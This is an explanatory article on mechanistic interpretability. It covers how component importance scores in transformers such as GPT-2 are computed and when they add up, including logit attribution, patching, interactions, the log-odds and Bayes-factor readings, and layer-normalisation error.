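# Adding up component importance scores in neural network circuits, and the interactions that break the sum

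## What is a component score, and what would it mean for scores to add up?

Component importance scores are numbers that express how much each part of a neural network contributes to something the network does. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the parts of a trained model compute its answers. A typical study scores the parts of a language model on one narrow task, ranks them, and treats the highest-ranked parts as the explanation of the behaviour. Researchers often then add the scores, for instance to predict what removing a group of parts would do. Whether the sum is meaningful depends on the kind of score and on how much the parts affect one another.

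### A language model as a running sum

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The logit difference between two tokens is one token's logit minus the other's. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and is the usual unit for component scores.

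The model is a transformer, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in the form that makes scoring possible. The model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between token positions. It weights the positions up to the current one (it "attends" to them) and copies some of the information there to the current position. An MLP layer is a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time.

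Each head and MLP layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so it makes sense to treat a single head as a component. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the rescaled stream and that token's direction.

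A component's output stays in the sum that reaches the unembedding and also forms part of the input to every later layer. Most of the trouble with adding scores comes from this second use.

### Indirect object identification

The standard test case is a small grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they gave GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object and the only name that appears just once. They measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the repeated one.

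The sentence above is a clean prompt. The corrupted version, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", has the same grammar but no repeated name, so nothing in it favours Mary over John. Each name is a single token, so the two prompts line up position by position, and a researcher can copy the model's internal state at any position from one run into the other.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 heads in all, and Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26. A circuit is the set of components behind a behaviour, together with the connections between them. Its heads fall into seven groups:

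- **Previous-token heads** (2) copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, "went".
- **Induction heads** (4) act at the second "John", attend to "went", and use what the previous-token heads left there to signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- **Duplicate-token heads** (3) produce the same signal by a shorter route, attending from the second "John" straight to the first.
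- **S-inhibition heads** (4) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John" (S stands for subject).
- **Name mover heads** (3) attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and write it into the output.
- **Negative name mover heads** (2) attend in the same way but write against the name they attend to.
- **Backup name mover heads** (8) mostly matter when the name movers are missing. With all three name movers knocked out at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

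Labels for attention heads usually give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers, so the circuit contains only heads, although the model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

### How researchers score a component

Direct logit attribution reads a score off a single run. Take the vector $v_i$ that component $i$ writes at the last position, and the unembedding directions $u$ of the two names. The component's contribution to the logit difference is

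$$s_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale by which layer normalisation divided the stream in that run. A positive $s_i$ means that the component wrote towards Mary. Some accounts leave $\sigma$ out: *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits a logit into linear contributions "ignoring layer normalization".

The other scores come from intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component's information by setting its output to a fixed value and letting the rest of the model run. Zero is the simplest value, but later components may depend on the average level of what they receive, and Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results. They instead used the component's mean output over prompts with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over IOI prompts would still have carried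 the information that a name was repeated.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation (its output in a given run) with its activation from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Noising inserts the component's corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activation was necessary. Denoising inserts the clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two directions are not symmetric, because a clean activation from layer 9 already carries the results of the clean computation in layers 0 to 8. Denoising a name mover can therefore restore much of the answer while the S-inhibition heads are still corrupted, since the copied activation already reflects their clean outputs.

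Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it, by multiplying the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation.

All patching scores depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) noised every head in GPT-2 small. The induction head L5H5 ranked second of 144 when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. In the second case, both the clean and corrupted prompts contain a repeated name, so noising a head that helps detect repetition has less effect.

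Papers also differ over signs. From here on, an effect is a drop in logit difference:

$$E(i) = \text{LD}(\text{clean run}) - \text{LD}(\text{clean run with } i \text{ replaced})$$

A positive effect means that the component was helping the model produce the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a mean noising effect of −1.25 for the negative name mover L10H7, so corrupting it improves the model's performance by 1.25 on average. The denoising effect is also performance with the clean component minus performance with the corrupted one, so a patch that restores the answer also scores positive.

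### Direct and total effect

Noising L9H9 changes the head's own term in the final sum, and may also change the term of any later component that takes the head's output as input. The direct effect counts only the first change, while the total effect counts both.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took these definitions from the statistics of causal inference. They measure the direct effect by changing a component while holding all the others at their values from the original run, and the total effect by changing the component and letting later components respond. They subtract in the opposite order, original value from changed value, so removing a helpful component counts as a negative effect. *Successor Heads* (2023) computes the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the residual stream and adding the ablated output at the end of the model, where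 no later component can respond.

With the normalisation scale held fixed, direct logit attribution equals the direct effect of setting a component to zero. If the component's output is replaced with another vector instead, the direct effect is the component's attribution in the original run minus the replacement's attribution. Ablation and noising, as researchers normally run them, measure the total effect.

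A component's direct effect can differ greatly from its total effect. McGrath and colleagues point out that only a component that writes at the last position can directly affect the next token, because anything written elsewhere needs a later attention head to carry it there. What the induction heads write at the second "John" has zero direct effect, yet noising L5H5 lowers the task metric by 1.08 on average. The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect, when later components make up for a loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, a difference that would be zero if nothing downstream depended on the head.

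The meaning of "direct" varies slightly between papers. Wang and colleagues found the name movers with their path patching method, which counts a path as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it passes through MLP layers. Under the stricter definition, an MLP layer's response belongs to the indirect part.

### Two ways for scores to add up

A researcher who says that component scores add up may mean that the contributions in a run sum to that run's output. The direct logit attributions of every head and MLP layer, plus the small terms for the embedding and the biases, sum to the logit difference. This is an identity within one run, and it holds because the residual stream is a sum.

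Set additivity is a claim about what happens across runs. Write $E(S)$ for the joint effect, the drop in logit difference when a researcher noises or ablates all the components in a set $S$ together. Set additivity holds when the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects:

$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} E(i)$$

Component scores are not guaranteed to add up in this way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, sums attributions over sets of heads but states that it does not assume the sum decomposes the true effect of an intervention. A study that ranks components by their single effects and then removes the top twenty together relies on something close to set additivity, whether or not it states that assumption.

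An invented model with three components, A, B and C, shows how one of these claims can hold while another fails. The logit difference is exactly the sum of what the three components write. In the intact model, A writes 3, B writes 1 and C writes 0. C is in a later layer than A and writes 2 whenever A's output is missing. Removing a component sets its output to zero.

| Removed | A writes | B writes | C writes | Logit difference | Effect |
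|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | – |
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In all eight rows, the contributions sum exactly to the logit difference, but set additivity still fails. A has a single effect of 1 and C has a single effect of 0, but removing both lowers the logit difference by 3. The single effects of all three components sum to 2, while their joint effect is 4. Additivity fails only for sets that contain both A and C.

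Using the direct contributions instead does not make the prediction correct in general. They give the right answer for all three components together (3 + 1 + 0 = 4), because no component is left to respond. For A alone, they predict a loss of 3, but the actual loss is 1.

The cross-interaction of two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects. For A and C it is +2, and a positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a real case in GPT-2 small, on prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. Ablating the MLP layer MLP1 lowered their logit-difference measure by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so about a fifth of the joint effect appears in neither single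 score.

The sum of single effects can also be too high. In the IOI circuit, noising the induction head L5H5 lowers performance by 1.08, and noising the S-inhibition head L8H6 lowers it by 1.21. Their cross-interaction is −0.50, so noising both lowers performance by 1.79, not the roughly 2.30 that the sum predicts. The S-inhibition head passes on a signal that the induction head helps supply, so noising either head removes part of the other's contribution.

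## Why are contributions added as log-odds and not as probabilities?

Every component adds its output to one running sum, and the model turns that sum into probabilities only in its last step. Until then, the contributions are in logits. The difference between two logits is exactly a log-odds, which is also the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add. Each component's contribution can therefore be compared to a piece of evidence, though this comparison is much looser than the link between logits and log-odds.

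### From logits to log-odds

If token $a$ has logit $\ell_a$, the softmax gives it the probability

$$p_a = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

The denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}} = e^{\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \log\frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}} = \ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}$$

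The ratio on the left is the odds of Mary against John, and its logarithm is the log-odds. A language model also gives probability to many other tokens, so the logit difference $x$ determines Mary's probability only if we assume that the next token is one of the two names. On that assumption, Mary's probability is $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and John's is one minus that. The mean difference of 3.56 in the IOI task then corresponds to 97.2% for Mary, however much probability the model gives to words like "the" or "her".

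Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. A single logit therefore has no natural zero, but the difference between two logits does.

### Bayes' rule as a sum

Log-odds also turn up in the theory of how evidence should change a belief. Let $H$ be a hypothesis, $\neg H$ its negation and $E$ a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives $P(H \mid E) = P(E \mid H)P(H)/P(E)$, and the same for $\neg H$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(E)$, much as the softmax denominator dropped out above:

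$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the hypothesis than under its negation. The statistician I. J. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, calls its logarithm the weight of evidence, $W(H:E)$, where the colon means "provided by". Taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into addition, which Good's 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence* states as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

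In the survey's example, a die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die (1/3 against 1/6), so each six multiplies the odds of loading by a Bayes factor of 2. Any other number multiplies them by 4/5 (2/3 against 5/6). Turing measured the logarithms of such factors in decibans, which are tenths of a base-10 log unit. A six is worth about +3 decibans and any other number about −1, so the evidence from a series of throws can be added up.

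For two pieces of evidence, Good gives the general rule:

$$W(H : E_1 \,\&\, E_2) = W(H : E_1) + W(H : E_2 \mid E_1)$$

The last term is the weight of $E_2$ once $E_1$ is known. It equals the plain weight of $E_2$ when the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, both if $H$ is true and if $H$ is false. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* gives this condition for weights to add in Theorem 2 and credits the result to Turing.

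Two throws of the unknown die are not independent, because a six on the first makes it more likely that the die is loaded, and so that the second will also be a six. But they are conditionally independent, because for someone who knows which die it is, the first throw gives no information about the second. Their weights therefore add.

Probabilities have no such rule. Good criticises a proposal to measure support for a hypothesis by the increase in its probability. On that measure, a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 counts the same as a rise from 3/4 to 1, although only the second makes the hypothesis certain. Adding 1/4 to 0.9 gives 1.15, which is not a valid probability.

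Neural networks do this kind of addition in every linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. An appendix to *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) relates linear layers to Bayes' rule in log-odds form, where a sum can combine many independent pieces of evidence. A naive Bayes classifier combines the evidence from the words of a text in the same way. It is called naive because it treats the words as conditionally independent whether or not they are.

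### Two components that each add 2

Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −4 for the right answer and two components each add 2, regardless of what the other does. Each component multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If there are only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 1.8% with neither component, 11.9% with one and 50% with both.

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability | Log-probability | Right answer on top? |
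|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% | −4.02 | no |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 11.9% | −2.13 | no |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | −0.69 | tie |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% | −0.13 | yes |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% | −0.02 | yes |

In log-odds, the effects of the two components add exactly. In probability, each component alone raises the result by 10.1 percentage points, while both together raise it by 48.2. A researcher working in probabilities would see 28 points more than the two separate gains combined and might conclude that the components interact.

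Removing the components from the full model gives the opposite impression. Removing either one lowers the probability from 50% to 11.9%, a loss of 38.1 points. The two losses sum to 76.2 points, but removing both components lowers the probability by only 48.2. The cross-interaction is now −28 points, which would normally suggest that the components are redundant. If the starting log-odds are −2 instead of −4, the apparent interaction disappears. One component then raises the probability from 11.9% to 50%, both raise it to 88.1%, and the gains add exactly.

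The same shift in log-odds changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts, because the curve that relates the two is steepest at 50%. A small shift $\delta$ changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is about 14 times as large at 50% as at 1.8%. Components whose contributions add exactly in log-odds can therefore appear to interact when their effects are measured in probability, and the sign of that interaction can depend on the model's starting probability.

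### Choosing a metric

Heimersheim and Nanda compare logit difference, log-probability, probability and accuracy as ways to score a patch, and trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Their main argument is that a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference. For example, a head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name adds 1 to the logit difference on an IOI prompt, whatever the other components have written. Its effect on the probability could be anything from almost nothing to about 24 points, depending on what the other components contribute. To add a fixed 20 points to the probability, or to multiply the logit difference by 1.5, the head would have to adjust its output to theirs.

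They offer this as an intuition, with exceptions. It leaves out the normalisation before the logits, and it fails for a component whose output depends on the current logit difference. It also explains only why log-odds are a sensible unit. If a later component responds when an earlier one is missing, their effects will still interact in log-odds.

Log-probability rises almost as fast as log-odds while the right answer is unlikely, but levels off as that answer becomes likely. In the table above, successive steps of 2 in log-odds raise log-probability by 1.89, 1.43, 0.57 and 0.11. At the IOI average of 3.56, removing a component that contributes 1 to the log-odds would lower the log-probability by less than 0.05 in the two-answer case, so a substantial contributor could look negligible.

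Accuracy is worse for scoring single components, because it changes only when the log-odds cross a threshold. If the log-odds start at −3 and two components each add 2, neither alone changes the top answer, so each scores zero, but together they do change it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous metrics for exploring a model, but consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

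The metrics can disagree within a single experiment. In one patching example on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the logit difference rises modestly around layer 17, while the probability jumps. The log-probability is nearly flat after that layer. The rank of the right answer changes abruptly around layer 15 and barely changes elsewhere.

A patch can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit instead of raising the right one's. If the corrupted run strongly favours John, any patch that damages the model enough to make its output more uniform will seem to move it towards Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. The metric also leaves out anything that raises both names' logits equally, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between them but hides how it predicts that a name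 should come next.

### Is a contribution a Bayes factor?

The logit difference is a sum of contributions, and Bayes' rule makes the final log-odds a sum of weights of evidence. Any numbers that add up to a log-odds have this form, so the form alone doesn't show that the contributions are weights of evidence. A contribution of 2 represents a Bayes factor of 7.4 only if whatever the component detected is 7.4 times as common when the answer is Mary as when it is John. A contribution is calibrated if it meets this condition.

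With several pieces of evidence, the exact formula is

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(E_i \mid H, E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}{P(E_i \mid \neg H, E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}$$

Each term is conditional on all the evidence before it. Marginal Bayes factors, which are computed from each piece of evidence alone, can correctly replace these terms only if the evidence is conditionally independent.

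The clearest failure occurs when two heads read the same cue. Suppose the cue has a Bayes factor of 7.4 and each head adds 2 to the logit difference when the cue is present. Together they add 4, which moves the model from even odds to a probability of 98.2%. The evidence justifies only 88.1%, because the second head has detected nothing new. As Good points out, a second use of the same evidence has a Bayes factor of 1 and a weight of zero. The contributions still sum exactly to the model's logit difference, but the model is overconfident.

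Partial overlap produces a milder version of the same effect. Suppose each of two cues appears 80% of the time if $H$ is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so that each alone has a Bayes factor of 4. Once the first cue has appeared, the second follows 90% of the time if $H$ is true and 60% of the time if it is false, so it adds a factor of only 1.5. The combined Bayes factor is therefore 6, but adding the two cues' separate log-odds would give 16. Starting from even odds, the correct probability is 86%, while the sum would give 94%.

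A model can be well calibrated even if its components are not. The usual training loss depends on the model's output probabilities, which are determined by the sum of the contributions. Suppose two heads read the same cue, and its log Bayes factor is +2. Each head could write +1, which would make the total correct although neither contribution matched the log Bayes factor. They could also write +2 and 0, or +3 and −1.

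Dependence between pieces of evidence also differs from interaction between components. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) similarly distinguishes causal mechanisms inside a model from causal processes behind its data. If two heads read the same cue in parallel and each write +2, they count the evidence twice, yet removing one lowers the total by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so set additivity holds exactly. Conversely, components that read conditionally independent cues can still interact if one takes the other's output as input. Independent evidence therefore does not guarantee that component scores add, and additive scores are not a sign of sound Bayesian reasoning.

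All three name movers in the IOI circuit rely on the same signal about which name to avoid, so they don't seem to provide independent evidence. Their contributions can sum to a sensible total, but there is little reason to think that each is the Bayes factor of a separate piece of evidence.

The Bayesian reading seems to be an informal intuition so far for individual components of a trained language model. The LessWrong post *logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits* gives the fullest account of it. The post compares parallel circuits to forecasters with separate sources of information, whose odds can be multiplied. If ten forecasters each put an event at 2 to 1, the combined odds are 1,024 to 1. The post suggests that image classifiers may combine evidence from an animal's nose and ears in this way, and that networks trained on modular addition may do the same with their parallel circuits.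 It also says that the idea is "not a theorem" and breaks down once the model becomes complicated.

The forecaster rule also needs a correction when the prior odds are not even. Each forecast already includes the prior, so adding the log-odds of two forecasts counts it twice, and one copy must be subtracted. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10% and two forecasters with independent information each arrive at 50%. Adding their log-odds gives 50%, but each has seen evidence with a Bayes factor of 9, so the correct combined probability is 90%. Likewise, the prior may enter a model's sum only once, for instance through a bias, rather than through every component.

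Two more formal papers address related questions. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) constructs a transformer that adds log-odds, which is exact for independent evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models examples in the prompt as accumulated evidence, and steering (adding a vector to the language model's activations) as a change in the prior. The two effects add in log-odds, so a slight change in either can cause a sudden shift in behaviour, much like the jump from 11.9% to 50% above. This supports log-odds as the scale for a whole model's behaviour, but neither paper shows that a particular head in a trained model contributes a calibrated Bayes factor.

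### Factual recall by added contributions

The best-known example of separate contributions combining into an answer comes from factual recall. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It used direct logit attribution and split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from, separating the part due to the subject ("The Colosseum") from the part due to the relation ("is in the country of").

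They found four mechanisms at the last token:

- **Subject heads** draw mainly on the subject and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" or "Rome", even when the question asks for something else. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one still raises "basketball".
- **Relation heads** draw mainly on the relation and raise many possible answers of the right kind, such as "Italy" and "Spain", with little regard to the subject.
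- **Mixed heads** draw on both.
- **MLP layers** raise many answers of the right kind, much as relation heads do.

A subject head may not distinguish the country from the city, and a relation head may not distinguish Italy from Spain. Both kinds of head raise the score of "Italy", so it can have the highest total even if neither kind alone would have ranked it first.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, at +0.5. Numbers that pass only one test score −0.5, and the rest score −1.5.

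Their definition of "additive" is narrower than either sense of adding up introduced earlier. It requires several components that each raise the right answer independently, have meaningfully different effects across the vocabulary, and reinforce one another on the right answer. Two identical components do not qualify, although their contributions sum just as exactly. By this definition, the three name movers in the IOI circuit would probably not count as an additive mechanism on their own.

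A component's measured contribution also depends on which logits are compared. A relation head that raises every country's logit equally contributes nothing to the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain", but it may determine the difference between "Italy" and "Rome". Chughtai and colleagues therefore looked at the right answer's logit relative to the average over all logits, along with the logits of many wrong answers. They criticise the IOI study for comparing only "Mary" with "John", which leaves out the part of the model that determines that the answer should be a name.

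They speculate that it is easier for models to combine evidence from several simple circuits than to build one deep circuit. Since the softmax exaggerates differences between logits, small boosts to wrong answers do little harm as long as the right answer gets more of them. This is close to Bayesian updating, but they did not test whether the contributions match real Bayes factors. Their results suggest some double counting, because information about the subject spreads to the relation tokens. When a mixed head reads from both the subject and relation tokens, it can therefore count some of the subject information twice.

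### Adding over components is not adding over words

A different result can seem to contradict all this. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer without positional information cannot represent an additive model of its input, apart from trivial cases. An additive model gives every token a weight and adds the weights:

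$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

Here $F$ is the log-odds between two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. A naive Bayes classifier has exactly this form.

The proof uses a sequence that repeats one token. An attention head's weights always sum to 1, so its output is a weighted average of the vectors it takes from the tokens. If the tokens are all the same, the vectors are too, and the average is the same for one copy as for ten. The rest of the layer then receives the same input and produces the same output, and so does every later layer. An additive model adds $w$ for each further copy, so the transformer cannot match it unless $w$ is zero.

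Real transformers have positional information and could in principle tell the sequences apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that undoing the averaging would be too hard for a network of reasonable size, and they report a test on artificial data. They drew words from a vocabulary of ten, gave each word a fixed weight, and generated labels from the sum of the weights. Simple fully connected networks learned the relationship fairly well, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models gave almost the same output however often the word "perfect" appeared.

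As an alternative to additive scores, they propose SLALOM, the softmax-linked additive log odds model, which gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the log-odds it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight in the average when other tokens are present. Suppose "perfect" has a value of 2, and "boring" has a value of −1 and three times the weight. Their weighted average is (2 − 3)/4 = −0.25, while adding the values would give +1.

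In tests that removed up to ten tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. On a benchmark that deletes tokens to test explanations, the additive method SHAP did as well as SLALOM on average. Single scores per token may therefore be enough to find the important words, even where their sum predicts the output badly.

None of this affects the sum over components within a run. An attention head may write the same vector whether a review contains "perfect" once or ten times, but that vector is still added to the residual stream. Leemann and colleagues make a separate claim, ruling out fixed word scores that add up across different inputs.

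Averaging complicates the Bayesian reading because it is a poor way to accumulate independent evidence. Mohammadpour and Franke examined a case where the right answer is known. They trained 45 small transformers, with two layers and about 4,000 parameters each, on shuffled groups of three symbols. One symbol stood for a hidden cause with two possible values, and the other two were effects that each matched the cause with probability $p$, set to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. The effects are conditionally independent given the cause, so their weights of evidence should add. One effect shifts the log-odds of the cause up or down by $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Two that agree shift it by $2\lambda$, and two that disagree cancel out. At $p = 0.8$, a single effect gives odds of 4 to 1, and two that agree give 16 to 1.

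Each model had one context in which it was never trained to predict the cause after both effects. Its predictions there were still far closer to the Bayesian answer than a random baseline was, although the error was about ten times the overall average. Attention combined the symbols into a signal for the direction of the evidence, and the models used the final layer normalisation to track how many symbols they had seen, rather than simply adding one $\lambda$ for each effect. The strength of the combined evidence thus depended partly on a rescaling of the whole residual stream, which no single component writes.

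## When do contributions sum exactly to the model's output?

A model's output splits into an exact sum of contributions wherever the computation is linear. In a transformer, the path from the final residual stream to the logits is linear except for the final layer normalisation, which divides the whole stream by a scale that depends on everything in it. Researchers get an exact sum by treating that scale as a constant. They can extend the sum to earlier layers by treating attention patterns and other selection steps as constants too. The sum is exact for one run on one input, but it can predict poorly what the model would do if a component were removed.

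### Deriving direct logit attribution

Write the final residual stream at the last position as $x$, with $e$ for the embedding, $c_i$ for the output of each head or MLP layer, and $b$ for the bias terms:

$$x = e + \sum_i c_i + b$$

Layer normalisation subtracts the average $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma$, and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

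$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so it makes no difference whether the model does it once for the whole stream or separately for each component's output. The weights $\gamma$ are the same for every input. A researcher can therefore fold both steps into the direction that separates the two names, $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$. Call the resulting direction $d$. The logit difference is then

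$$\text{LD} = \frac{e \cdot d}{\sigma} + \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot d}{\sigma} + \frac{b \cdot d}{\sigma} + \beta \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

The terms in the middle sum are the direct logit attributions. Everything after the division is linear, so a head's term splits further into one part for each position it attends to, and an MLP layer's term splits into one part for each neuron.

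This derivation is exact because $\sigma$ is the value that the run actually produced. However, $c_i \cdot d/\sigma$ only approximates how much the logit difference would drop if component $i$ wrote nothing, because removing $c_i$ from the stream would also change $\sigma$.

### What a frozen scale hides

An invented model has two components and a normalisation that divides the stream by its length. Component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the normalised stream is (0.6, 0.8). The logit is the first coordinate, 0.6.

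With the scale held at 5, A contributes 3/5 = 0.6 to the logit and B contributes 0. But if B writes nothing, the stream is (3, 0), its length is 3, and the logit rises to 1. B therefore lowers the logit by 0.4, even though it writes nothing in the direction the logit is read from.

| Removed | Contribution with the scale held at 5 | Actual drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | −0.4 |
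| Sum of the two | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A and B together | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No single set of scores here both adds up to the logit and correctly predicts the effect of removing each component. The frozen contributions add up to the logit, 0.6, but B's contribution doesn't match how much the logit drops when B is removed. Using the actual drops as scores gives the correct effect for each component, but a sum of only 0.2.

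Holding the scale at its recorded value, or "freezing" the normalisation, is the usual practice in interpretability work, according to Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. A little algebra gives the size of the error. Let $s$ be a component's frozen contribution, $L$ the whole logit difference apart from the constant $\beta$ term, and $k$ the original scale divided by the scale after removal. Then

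$$\text{direct effect} - s = (k-1)(s - L)$$

For B, $k$ is 5/3, $s$ is 0 and $L$ is 0.6, so the error is −0.4. For A, the error is zero because A supplies the entire logit.

The formula suggests that freezing distorts small scores the most. Suppose that removing a head shrinks the scale by 1% on an IOI prompt with the average logit difference of 3.56. If the head's frozen contribution is 1, the error is about −0.03, which hardly matters. If its contribution is 0.01, the error is about −0.04, so the true direct effect has the opposite sign from the score.

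Changing the scale multiplies every term by the same factor. If we ignore the constant term, this can make the model more or less confident in "Mary" but cannot make it prefer "John". It also does not change the ranking of frozen contributions within a run.

### Models without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues removed the problem by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed average value throughout each of the four GPT-2 models, which makes every normalisation step linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they made the change one block at a time and fine-tuned in between. GPT-2 small needed 300 fine-tuning steps in total.

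They then compared each attention head's direct logit attribution with its direct effect, which they computed by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The test used 1,000 sequences of ordinary text and measured the logit of the correct next token. In the original GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two numbers was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In a control model with the same fine-tuning but its normalisation intact, the gap was 58%. In the model without normalisation, it was zero, as follows from the algebra.

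The 49% figure pools every head, including those with small effects, where the relative error is likely to be worst, so it does not imply that the attribution of a name mover head on an IOI prompt is off by half. It also concerns a single logit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) points out that GPT-2's raw logits can be around −100. If such an offset passes through the normalisation, a 1% change of scale moves a logit by about 1, and most of that movement cancels in the difference between two names. The error could well be smaller for logit differences, which the experiment did not measure.

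Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate. Many researchers had suspected that normalisation was a main cause of error in this gradient-based estimate, so Baroni and colleagues compared the estimate with real activation patching on 480 IOI prompts. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where the estimate is known to be poor. The improvement from removing normalisation averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, which is effectively zero. Other nonlinear steps must account for most of the error.

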